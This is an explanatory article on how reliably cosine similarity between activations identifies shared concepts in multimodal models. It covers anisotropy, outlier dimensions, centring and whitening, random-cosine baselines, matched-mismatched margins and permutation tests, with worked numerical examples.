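# How reliably does similarity between internal activations identify concepts in multimodal models?

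## What is compared when two activations are said to represent the same concept?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes more than one kind of input, most often images and text. It converts each input into a set of internal vectors, which are lists of numbers. Researchers compare these vectors to find out whether the model represents a picture of a thing and the word for it as one concept. They usually use cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction on a scale from −1 to 1, and they often read a high score as a sign of a shared concept.

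*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) compares activations for the word "apple" with activations for 100 photographs of apples, 100 photographs of oranges and, as a control, 100 images of white noise in Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google. If the model has one concept of apple for both text and pictures, the word should have a higher similarity score with the apple photographs than with the orange ones. Computing this score takes several decisions, each of which can change the result.

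### The models

CLIP, which OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is a contrastive dual encoder. It has two separate networks, one for images and one for text, that each turn an input into a single vector in a common space. According to *Attentive Mask CLIP* (2022), the image vector comes from an extra token in front of the image's patches (the small squares into which the network divides a picture), and the text vector comes from a marker after the last word. During training, each image and its own caption count as a match, and the same image with any other caption in the batch counts as a mismatch. Training adjusts both networks to give matches a higher cosine similarity than mismatches, so cosine similarity is part of CLIP's training objective.

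The same score can also be used to classify images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that has one caption per candidate ("An image of an apple", "An image of an orange") and picks the caption with the highest cosine to the photograph. Only the ranking matters, so the top caption is chosen whether its cosine is 0.3 or 0.9.

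Most chat assistants that accept pictures use a different design, the adapter-based vision-language model. An early example is LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), which passes the image through CLIP's image encoder and multiplies the resulting features by a trainable matrix to produce visual tokens. Each visual token is a vector that represents one patch of the image and has the same number of dimensions as the language model's word vectors. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that LLaVA uses 576 patches, whose visual tokens go before the text tokens in a single sequence. The language model then processes the whole sequence, with the picture represented by what *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls "visual words".

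Training does not directly optimize the cosine similarity in these models. Wybitul and colleagues point out that Gemma learns to predict the next text token with visual tokens in its input, and that nothing in this objective requires the visual tokens of an apple to lie near the word "apple". Whether they do has to be measured, which is why most research on similarity concerns this type of model.

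Some vision-language models keep visual tokens out of the sequence. *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (Suharitdamrong et al., 2026) compares the LLaVA arrangement with layer-wise injection, in which each layer of the language model receives its own projection of the image encoder's output. With layer-wise injection, a patch of apple skin has no single vector that develops from layer to layer, so a plot of its similarity to the word at successive layers compares separate projections.

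Text-prompted segmentation models return regions of an image. Meta's SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) takes a short noun phrase such as "red apple" and marks the pixels of every matching object.

### Activations and the cosine

A language model of the usual kind, a transformer, is a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes for one token or image patch at one layer. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it:

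activation after layer ℓ = activation before layer ℓ + output of layer ℓ

Part of that output comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. By the late layers, the vector at the word "apple" can therefore carry information about the rest of the prompt, and the vector at a patch about the rest of the picture.

The quantities are lopsided. Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, work with three models in which an image of 448 × 448 pixels becomes 256 visual tokens. In the largest of them, Gemma 3 12B, each activation has 3,840 numbers. One photograph of an apple thus amounts to 983,040 numbers at every layer, while the word "apple", if it forms a single token, amounts to 3,840. The cosine accepts exactly two vectors of equal length:

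cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

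Suppose activations had three numbers each, with (1, 2, 2) for the word "apple", (2, 3, 6) for a photograph of an apple and (6, 3, 2) for a photograph of an orange. Their lengths are 3, 7 and 7. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. For the word and the apple photograph, the dot product is 2 + 6 + 12 = 20, so the cosine is 20/21, or about 0.95. For the word and the orange photograph, the dot product is 6 + 6 + 4 = 16, so the cosine is 16/21, or about 0.76. Doubling every number in the apple photograph's vector doubles both the dot product and the vector's length, so the cosine stays the same. Without the apple's 0.95 for comparison, the orange's 0.76 would look like a good match.

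### What researchers decide before they apply it

A word's activation depends on the context in which the word appears and the position where the activation is taken. Wybitul and colleagues put "apple" into the model's chat format as if a user had typed it, and take the activation at the word's own position, averaging over tokens if the word spans several. They adapted this from a 2025 method by Lindsey, who wrote "Tell me about" before the word and took the activation at the last position of the prompt. The change suits their interest in early layers, where attention has had little chance to move information from the word to later positions.

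Studies also differ in which layers they use. Wybitul and colleagues ran their main experiments at seven layers of Gemma 3 4B, from layer 1 to layer 30 of 34. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses one layer at about two-thirds of the model's depth. Whether both vectors come from the same layer matters too. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) uses the same cosine formula to compare a visual token at one layer with the same token at the next, but the result measures how much a layer changes the token, not whether two inputs share a concept.

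The comparison requires reducing the photograph's 256 vectors to one vector or one score. Xing and colleagues average over all visual tokens. For the fruit comparison, Wybitul and colleagues also average, and they separately report the highest similarity of any single patch. These two measures can differ greatly. If the apple covers 32 of the 256 patches, each with a cosine of 0.6 to the word, and the tablecloth patches all score 0, the maximum is 0.6 and the average of the patch scores is 0.075. Averaging the activations before taking the cosine generally gives yet another number, because longer vectors weigh more in the average and opposing components cancel. The maximum can also mislead, because a single outlier patch can determine it.

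In their main experiments, which synthesise images to match a word, Wybitul and colleagues average over image patches, giving more weight to those near the centre and those that already resemble the word. With weights of this kind, a photograph's vector depends on the word it is compared with. The vector compared with "apple" differs from the one compared with "orange" because each favours the patches that most resemble its own word.

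Either side of the comparison can be the activation from a single input or a concept vector, which is a direction estimated from examples. Mangal and colleagues average CLIP's text vectors over several captions that mention the concept in different ways. Savietto and colleagues average activations from many images that contain the concept, subtract the mean of all their activations and scale the result to length 1. They compare this with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect the concept from activations. The direction the probe learns becomes the concept vector. Savietto and colleagues warn that a probe can learn any shortcut that happens to separate its training images.

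This subtraction, called centring, is meant to remove what nearly all inputs have in common. The choice of baseline affects what remains. Wybitul and colleagues subtract the mean of 100 assorted words, including "gondola" and "knowledge", so their vector for "apple" can keep whatever marks it as a fruit. Xing and colleagues subtract the mean of the six emotions they study, which leaves what sets each emotion apart from the other five. With only apples and oranges, subtracting their mean from each would give two exactly opposite vectors, with a cosine of −1, regardless of how much the model's representations of the two fruits overlap.

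### Concepts as directions

The case for comparing activations by angle rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which in its popular form says that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits this form to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, but the idea is older. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one direction represented gender.

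*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims that "linear" can refer to: a simple classifier can read the concept from the activation, moving the activation along a direction changes the output accordingly, and an activation is a sum of concept directions, each with its own strength. Cosine similarity relies mostly on the third claim. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) adds the assumptions that the directions are nearly at right angles to one another and that only a few are active at a time, which let a model represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

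Even if those assumptions hold perfectly, the cosine between an activation and a concept's direction measures the concept's strength relative to the activation's length, not its absolute strength. Suppose an activation contains the apple direction with strength 3 and a table direction with strength 4, at right angles. Its length is 5, so its cosine with the apple direction is 3/5 = 0.6. Adding a crowded kitchen direction with strength 12, at right angles to both, raises the length to 13 and lowers the cosine to 3/13 ≈ 0.23, although the apple strength is still 3. When both vectors are raw activations, every feature they have in common raises the cosine, such as red, round and table for an apple and a tomato on the same table.

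Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. They list counterexamples to the strong version. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle, where no single direction corresponds to "later". The weak version is hard to refute, since finding one feature that is not a direction is little evidence about other features.

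Whether a feature appears to be represented linearly also depends on how the researcher defines it. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for black against white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Likewise, a failed search for an apple direction may mean that the model divides up fruit in some other way. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, location in the network, feature definition and dataset. The same is true of a similarity score that assumes linearity.

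### Three standards for "the same concept"

One standard is that a photograph and a word represent the same concept if their activation vectors point in similar directions after any pooling and centring.

A stricter reader will want interchangeable effects on behaviour. The test is steering: researchers alter the activations during a run and look at the output. Savietto and colleagues remove the component of each visual token along one concept vector and put the same amount back along another:

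h′ = h − (h · v_A) v_A + (h · v_A) v_B

If A is apple and B is orange, the intervention succeeds when the model is shown the apple photograph and reports an orange. Xing and colleagues use steering to compare images and text. They add a vector derived from images of an emotion to the model's activations, repeat the run with a vector derived from written stories about the same emotion, and compare how the model's answers change. If either vector can replace the other with the same effect, the two represent one concept as far as the model's behaviour is concerned.

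The remaining standard is spatial agreement, meaning that two representations of "apple" pick out the same region of a photograph. For example, the image patches most similar to the word "apple" can be compared with the mask that SAM 3 returns for the same word. Mask agreement is the area the two regions share divided by the area they jointly cover.

The similarity between two activations can differ from the similarity between the outputs they produce, because later layers need not use every direction equally. If an apple photograph has the activation (10, 1), an orange photograph has (10, −1), and the next layer uses only the second number, the activations have a cosine similarity of 0.98 but produce opposite outputs. The activations (10, 0, 1) and (0, 10, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.01 but produce the same output if the next layer uses only the third number.

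*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) gives a more general argument for networks with two linear layers, where the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden activation is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output the same for every input because the Q's cancel. But it changes the hidden activations, and their cosines can change too unless Q only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales them. For example, a Q that leaves (1, 0) in place and moves (0, 1) to (3, 1) raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.95 without affecting the output. Braun and colleagues use this freedom to arrange the hidden activations of a working network in the shape of an elephant. They also show that networks robust to noise in their weights have much less of this freedom and must use representations that reflect the task. Large trained models may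 be closer to that case, but we can't assume so for any given layer.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of measures for comparing whole networks, likewise advises against expecting representational and functional measures to correlate. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues instead that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity. The two papers disagree largely because they define similarity differently. The 2026 paper defines representational similarity by the information that representations preserve for reconstructing the entire input, and information that suffices for this also suffices for every task derived from the input. A cosine of 0.95 between the activations for a photograph and a word does not satisfy that definition.

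Masks diverge from both other standards. In a photograph of one red apple, the phrases "apple", "fruit" and "red object" should all yield the same region, so masks can agree perfectly even when the concepts differ. Other phrases have no settled extent. Carion and colleagues mention "mouse", which may be an animal or a device, and "mirror", which may or may not include the frame. Two annotators can therefore share the concept of a mirror and still draw different outlines. Averaging over patches discards location, so shuffling the 256 activations of the apple photograph changes neither their mean nor its cosine to the word.

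## Why can unrelated inputs have a similarity close to 1?

In the three-number example, the orange photograph and the word "apple" had a cosine of 0.76, but in real models the activations of unrelated inputs can have a cosine above 0.9. The usual cause is a common component, a part of the activation that nearly all inputs of a given kind share regardless of meaning. If all activations contain the same large vector, they point in roughly the same direction, and differences between inputs barely change the angle.

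### The arithmetic of a common component

Write the activations of two inputs as the common component m plus a part specific to each input:

a = m + s₁

b = m + s₂

Their dot product is

a · b = ‖m‖² + m · s₁ + m · s₂ + s₁ · s₂

Suppose both specific parts are at right angles to m and have the same length, ‖s‖. The two middle terms are then zero, and each activation has a squared length of ‖m‖² + ‖s‖². If c is the cosine between s₁ and s₂, the last term is c‖s‖², so

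cos(a, b) = (‖m‖² + c‖s‖²) / (‖m‖² + ‖s‖²)

For unrelated inputs, suppose the specific parts are also at right angles to each other, as independent directions nearly are when activations have thousands of numbers. Then c = 0, and

expected cosine of unrelated inputs = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖s‖²)

If the common component m has length 10 and the specific parts s₁ and s₂ each have length 2, two unrelated inputs have a similarity of 100/104, or about 0.962. Two related inputs whose specific parts have a cosine of 0.5 have a similarity of 102/104, or about 0.981. Centring subtracts m from both activations and leaves only s₁ and s₂, so the two similarities become 0 and 0.5.

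The narrow gap between 0.962 and 0.981 is an example of saturation, the crowding of similarity scores near their ceiling, so that differences in meaning hardly move them. If A is the expected cosine of unrelated inputs, the formula becomes

cos(a, b) = A + (1 − A)c

With A = 0.962, the scores for pairs ranging from unrelated to identical all fall between 0.962 and 1. Even a raw score as high as 0.95 would mean c = −0.3, with the specific parts pointing away from each other.

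Real activations differ in length, which further distorts raw scores. Suppose one photograph has an unusually strong specific part, of length 10 instead of 2. Its cosine with an ordinary unrelated input is 100 / (√200 × √104), or about 0.69. It will score lower against nearly everything than inputs with weak specific parts score against one another. After centring, all these unrelated pairs score 0. The formula also assumes that both inputs share the same mean m, but images and text can have different means, which can lower the scores between them.

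### Anisotropy

Anisotropy is the tendency of activations to point in similar directions. Researchers often measure it as the average cosine of random pairs, A in the formula. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured it at every layer of three language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, by sampling random words from different contexts. In GPT-2, the average was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer, layer 12. By the formula, an average of 0.6 means the common component is about 1.2 times as long as the specific part.

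A raw cosine score can mislead, as Ethayarajh shows with an example about measuring how much a word's activation changes with its context. Suppose the activations of one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. The word's activation hardly depends on context if random words average 0, but if random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word are on average less alike than two random words.

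Ethayarajh therefore subtracts each layer's average score for random pairs from the scores at that layer. Unrelated pairs then score 0, but the scores stay compressed because the adjusted score is (1 − A)c. A pair with c = 0.5 gets an adjusted score of 0.2 in a layer where A is 0.6, but only 0.019 in the worked example, where A is 0.962. Dividing the adjusted score by 1 − A would recover c if the formula's assumptions hold.

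Anisotropy can also be estimated without drawing pairs, by dividing the length of the average activation by the average length of the activations. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports this mean-norm ratio alongside the random-pair cosine. Under the equal-length assumption, the ratio is ‖m‖ / √(‖m‖² + ‖s‖²), and its square is the expected cosine of unrelated inputs.

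Unrelated inputs can also have similar activations in speech and image models. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of activations in both. The average was at least 0.2 in every layer of every speech model they tested. Several image transformers were strongly anisotropic in some layers. However, ViT had low averages in all layers, and MiT was close to isotropic, meaning that its activations pointed almost evenly in all directions. Most convolutional image networks, which don't rely on attention, were also isotropic.

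Godey and colleagues found anisotropy even in models that read characters or bytes and have no rare words in their vocabulary. This is evidence against an older explanation, that training a model to predict the next word causes anisotropy by repeatedly pushing the vectors of rare words in one shared direction. Godey and colleagues instead propose that attention is responsible. In attention, each token has a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how much information passes between them. Attention is sharp when a token gets nearly all its information from a few others, which requires some large dot products.

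Godey and colleagues added a common vector to the inputs of an untrained transformer layer and found that attention became sharper as the vector grew. In saved checkpoints of BERT models, they found that the average query and average key drifted along the same line during training, in the same or opposite directions, and attention sharpened. Both results support a link between sharp attention and a common component, but the training evidence comes only from text models. ViT and MiT also use attention, so their low scores cast doubt on the word "inherent" in the paper's title.

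### A few dominant dimensions

A common component could be spread across all of an activation's dimensions or concentrated in a few. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so researchers can measure each dimension's contribution. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) did this for BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, whose activations have 768 dimensions, using 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's last layer, one dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

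If such a dimension has a large, constant value, it raises every similarity score but leaves their order mostly intact, so the best match for "apple" is still the best match. If its value varies a lot from token to token, it also determines which pairs look similar.

Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity and checked how well the new similarities predicted the original ones. In layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the originals after one dimension was removed. In the last layer of GPT-2, they explained 82% after one dimension was removed and 23% after three. For Word2Vec, an older model with one fixed vector per word, they still explained over 98% after five were removed. A ranking by cosine similarity in the late layers of these transformers can therefore depend on fewer than 1% of the dimensions.

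The dimensions that dominated the cosine similarity responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Timkey and van Schijndel also set individual dimensions to zero and measured how the models' word predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant dimensions had almost no effect.

Dominant dimensions can still be useful to the model. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that many modern language models have last-layer dimensions that take extreme values for most inputs. It traces them to a simple strategy of always favouring frequent words. A researcher comparing concepts may want to remove these dimensions anyway, since "apple" and "carburettor" shouldn't look alike just because both activations favour "the" as the next word.

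### Massive activations

Some extreme values, called massive activations, appear only at particular tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds them at the start of a text and at tokens with little meaning of their own, such as full stops, always in the same few dimensions. Their size depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest in Llama-3-8B are 30 to 40.

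Vision-language models can inherit the effect from the language model they build on. According to *See What You Are Told* (2025), some visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533, where the marker at the start of the text also has them.

Some models produce extreme activation values, or spikes, much more often than others. *Mind the Spike* (Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 vision-language models on 300 photographs each. It counted a spike when a visual token had a value of at least 100 that was also at least 1,000 times the typical magnitude in its layer. Fifteen models had no spikes on any photograph. In the other ten, the share of photographs that produced a spike ranged from 1.7% to 100%. A looser criterion from earlier work, which compares a token's largest value with the other values in the same token, would flag nearly every visual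 token in most of the models.

The spikes tend to arise at visual tokens that have little in common with the rest of the image. For each visual token, Ngnawé and colleagues averaged the image's other visual tokens and measured how far the token extends in the direction of that average. In nine of the ten models, the token that later spiked ranked in the lowest tenth on this measure in 43 to 97% of the images with spikes, compared with 10% expected by chance.

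A single spike can dominate a pooled similarity score. Suppose a photograph has 256 visual tokens, one with a value of 7,680 in the spike dimension and the rest with 0. The average over the tokens is then 30 in that dimension. Let the rest of the average vector have length 10. Two unrelated photographs with this spike have a cosine similarity of 900/1,000 = 0.9, even if the remaining parts of their average vectors are at right angles. If two photographs are nearly identical but only one has the spike, their cosine similarity is 10/√1,000, or about 0.32.

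The second case is realistic. Ngnawé and colleagues could create or remove spikes in nine of the ten models by changing each colour value by at most one brightness level out of 255, which is too small to see. In one example, the largest value rose from 204 to 19,628 times the typical magnitude, but the model still answered "cheese" to a question about the picture. Across these attacks, yes-or-no answers stayed the same in 93 to 100% of attempts. Researchers who average visual tokens should therefore check for spikes before interpreting a high or low similarity score.

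### Other evidence from vision-language models

*Multimodal Representation Alignment for Cross-modal Information Retrieval* (2025) finds that embeddings from CLIP and BLIP, another image-text model, lie in a narrow cone, and that unrelated inputs often have a positive cosine. This happens even though CLIP's training lowers the cosine of mismatched pairs. CLIP can still pick the right caption, since that depends only on how the captions' cosines rank.

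In *The Alignment Illusion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Ding (2026) replaced every visual token with random noise of the same length in 13 adapter-based models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy on questions about images fell by 38 to 50 percentage points, but the similarity between visual and text tokens did not fall.

The main score compares the leading directions along which the visual tokens vary with those along which the text tokens vary. It is the cosine of the closest pair of directions that can be formed by combining directions within each set, not the cosine of two activations. In deep layers, this score came close to 1 whether the model had received a photograph or noise. Three other standard measures also failed to distinguish photographs from noise reliably.

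Wang and colleagues trace the high similarity scores to weights that visual and text tokens share. After attention, each layer passes every token through a small network, the MLP, whose last step is to multiply by a matrix. In the models they studied, this matrix stretches vectors more along some directions than others. The strongest stretch is on average 1.2 to 1.6 times the second strongest, while in a random matrix of the same shape the two would be about equal. The output therefore leans towards the same few directions whatever the input, and the effect builds up over the layers. Skipping the MLP changed the score about 3.5 times as much as skipping attention.

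This appears to conflict with the attention explanation, though the two groups measured different things in different models, and both mechanisms could operate at once. The noise result matters more for interpreting similarity scores. If noise can be as similar to text as a photograph is, a high score between photographs and text doesn't show that the model has recognised anything.

Crowding also depends on how the image enters the language model. *MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) compared LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, which connect different adapters to the same language model, Mistral-7B. The anisotropy of the visual tokens rose and then fell over the layers in LLaVA-NeXT, but was low throughout in OmniFusion. The study used only 16 examples. It also measured anisotropy as the share of variance along the strongest direction after centring, so its curves do not show cosine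 similarity between random pairs.

The two definitions can give opposite results. A round cloud of activations far from the origin has a high average cosine between random pairs but no dominant direction of variance. A long, thin cloud centred on the origin has an average cosine near 0, yet nearly all its variance lies along one line. Centring moves a cloud to the origin but doesn't change its shape. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) supplements the average cosine with IsoScore, which measures how evenly variance is spread over all dimensions.

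### Corrections and what they remove

**Centring** can remove nearly all of the excess similarity. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), which groups activations into clusters, centring lowered the average cosine between cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m and from 0.298 to −0.001 in the image model DINOv2. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) reports both raw and centred scores for the language model Llama 3.2. One comparison at layer 8 falls from 0.876 to 0.061, with an interval that includes 0. Some similarities stay high after centring, and another entry in the same table falls only from 1.000 to 0.976.

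The benefit of centring depends on how researchers use the scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) compares text, image and multimodal models with one another and finds that centring and rescaling improve the measured alignment for nearly all pairs of models and metrics. In *From Associations to Activations* (2026), which relates similarities between a language model's activations to its behaviour in word tasks, centring raised the average best fit (R²) only from 0.665 to 0.691. The gain may be small because, with a fixed common component, the raw score is A + (1 − A)c, a straight-line function of c, and a regression can absorb both the offset A and the scaling by 1 − A.

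Centring also removes any meaning that the whole baseline shares, such as food if every baseline photograph shows food. If the baseline is small, centring also makes the average cosine between different items noticeably negative. The apples and oranges with a cosine of −1 were the extreme case. For n baseline items of equal centred length, the average is exactly −1/(n − 1), because their centred vectors add up to zero. This is −0.01 for 100 items, but it would be −0.2 for the six emotions of Xing and colleagues, so a score of 0 between two of them would be higher than average.

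**Standardising** also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that a dimension that varies widely counts no more than any other. Timkey and van Schijndel tested centring and standardising on 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity. Centring alone brought the cosines closer to the human ratings in most models, but it failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions vary so much that they still dominate the cosine. Standardising was the most successful correction and improved on the raw cosines everywhere except in the early layers of BERT. However, it gives a dimension that hardly varies, and may contain only noise, the same weight as one the model uses heavily.

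**Removing the top principal components** goes further. This method subtracts the mean, then deletes the few directions along which the activations vary most, which needn't line up with single dimensions. One rule of thumb is to delete one direction for every hundred dimensions. This helps if those directions reflect punctuation or position. But in a collection of 100 apple photographs and 100 orange photographs, the direction of greatest variance may well be the difference between apples and oranges, and deleting it would remove the distinction being studied.

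**Whitening** rotates and rescales the activations so that they have the same variance in every direction. Unlike standardising, it removes correlations between dimensions, so it can correct a cloud of activations that is stretched at an angle to the axes. It needs a lot of data, however. Gemma 3 12B has 3,840 numbers per activation, but 200 photographs can vary in at most 199 independent directions. If a researcher whitens the activations from 200 photographs using only those photographs, every pair will normally have the same cosine, −1/199. Two photographs of apples would then be no more similar than a photograph of an apple and one of an orange. Using more data than dimensions, or whitening only the strongest few directions, avoids this extreme.

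**Rank-based comparison** replaces each number in an activation with its position in the order from smallest to largest, then correlates the two lists of positions. In an activation with 768 numbers, the largest gets rank 768 whether its value is 180 or 5. This limits the influence of a few dominant dimensions without requiring a baseline. But it discards the size of the differences, and it doesn't remove a common component spread over many dimensions, because that component also determines much of the order.

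### When ranks beat the cosine

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested when alternatives to cosine similarity work better. The study compared 19 similarity measures across 19 text encoders and seven datasets of labeled sentence pairs, scoring each measure by how well its ranking of the pairs agreed with the labels. In the nine encoders where one dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by 0.055 on average, and the rank-based measure improved it by 0.053. In the other ten encoders, the best alternative improved it by 0.001.

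A high random-pair cosine was a poorer guide than this concentration of variance, as four of the encoders show:

| Encoder | Average cosine of random pairs | Share of variance in one dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 15.0% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

Random sentences have higher cosine similarity in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, but E5-large belongs to the group of models where the alternatives to cosine brought almost no improvement. Its scores are high even for unrelated sentences, yet they still rank sentences usefully. In Qwen2.5-7B, one dimension varies enough to disturb the ranking, and the alternatives gained 0.067. A threshold such as "above 0.7 means the same concept" would therefore fail in E5-large, even though cosine works well there for finding the best match.

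Parupudi also removed the top ten principal components. In the nine concentrated encoders, the cosine's average correlation with the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the other measures lost most of their advantage over it. Removing ten random directions barely reduced that advantage. In the other ten encoders, removing the top ten components lowered the correlation by 0.014, which suggests that their leading directions contained some meaning.

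All 19 encoders process text, mostly in English, and each turns a short sentence into a single vector. It is still unknown whether the same rule holds between a photograph and a word. Ngnawé and colleagues found that a spike can appear for one photograph but not for a nearly identical one, so a single number for the whole model could miss the inputs on which the cosine fails.

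## How can a real match be told from chance and noise?

Centring brings the average similarity of unrelated inputs close to 0, but the similarity of individual pairs still varies around that average. A centred cosine of 0.1 between a photograph and a word could be due to chance or a weak match. It could also be a strong match whose score noise has lowered, because researchers estimate concept vectors from a limited number of examples.

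### The spread of random cosines

Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. To see why, take two random vectors of length 1 and rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis. The cosine is then simply the first entry of the other vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, and positive and negative entries are equally likely. The cosine therefore has an average of 0 and

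standard deviation = 1/√d

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, and about 95% of random cosines fall between −0.03 and 0.03. The spread is wider for vectors with fewer dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a standard deviation of 0.051 for text embeddings with 384 dimensions.

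The best of many scores tends to be higher by chance alone than a single score. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, work out how the smallest angle among many random vectors behaves. In 4,096 dimensions, the highest cosine between a word and 256 independent random patches would average about 0.044, and the largest of a million random cosines would be about 0.08.

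The 1/√d rule is too lenient for real activations. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives it for vectors whose entries are independent and average 0, but raw activations have a common component. At d = 4,096, a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance under this rule, and the average cosines of at least 0.2 that Godey and colleagues found in speech models would be about 13 or more standard deviations above 0.

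Centring corrects the average cosine but not the spread. If the centred activations vary evenly along only 50 of the 4,096 directions, their cosines scatter as they would in a 50-dimensional space, with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or about 0.14. A cosine of 0.1 could then easily arise by chance. Researchers rarely know how many directions matter, so measuring the spread on real pairs that don't match is safer.

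### Mismatched pairs as a baseline

The matched-mismatched margin is the average similarity of pairs that share a concept minus the average similarity of comparable pairs that do not:

margin = average cosine of matched pairs − average cosine of mismatched pairs

Mismatched pairs are comparable to matched ones if they come from the same layer, prompt and pooling method, and if their inputs differ from the matched ones only in the concept. If the mismatched image is white noise, a photograph of an apple could score higher with the word "apple" merely because it is a photograph. Using a photograph of an orange instead rules that out, and a photograph of a red tomato would also rule out a match based on colour and shape.

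It's best to have every word and every set of photographs on both sides of the subtraction. Suppose a model gives these average cosines:

| | Apple photographs | Orange photographs |
|---|---|---|
| "apple" | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| "orange" | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Testing only the word "apple" would give a margin of 0.05 in the right direction. With both words, the margin is (0.40 + 0.20)/2 − (0.35 + 0.30)/2 = −0.025. The sign changes because the apple photographs score higher with both words, and including both words in the comparison cancels that advantage.

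The margin, like Ethayarajh's subtraction of the random-pair average, removes a constant offset but leaves the scores in a narrow range, so a real match may have a margin of only 0.02. That is four standard deviations if the mismatched scores have a standard deviation of 0.005, but only 0.4 if they have one of 0.05, so a margin is hard to interpret without the spread of the mismatched scores.

### Retrieval accuracy

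Retrieval accuracy is the share of inputs whose highest-scoring candidate is the correct one. With n equally likely candidates, chance accuracy is 1/n. In the table above, both sets of photographs score higher with "apple", so accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. Only the order of the scores matters, as with CLIP's captions, so retrieval is useful even when the scores are all close to 1. However, it doesn't measure how strong a match is, and it depends heavily on the list of candidates. A model that picks "apple" over "bus" and "ladder" may still fail when "pear" is added.

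A related measure compares neighbours. For each image and its caption, it finds the k images most similar to the image and the k captions most similar to the caption, then counts how many image-caption pairs appear in both lists. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations of n items share k/(n − 1) of these neighbours on average. With k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 1%.

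### Permutation tests

A label-permutation test asks how often a score as high as the observed one would arise if the pairing meant nothing. The researcher keeps the words fixed, shuffles which photographs go with which word, and recomputes the margin or the accuracy. After K shuffles,

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

Gröger and colleagues use 200 shuffles in their simulations, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the activations, because the shuffled data have the same common component and dominant dimensions as the real data. It does require the items to be interchangeable when no relationship exists, and Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped samples need restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact.

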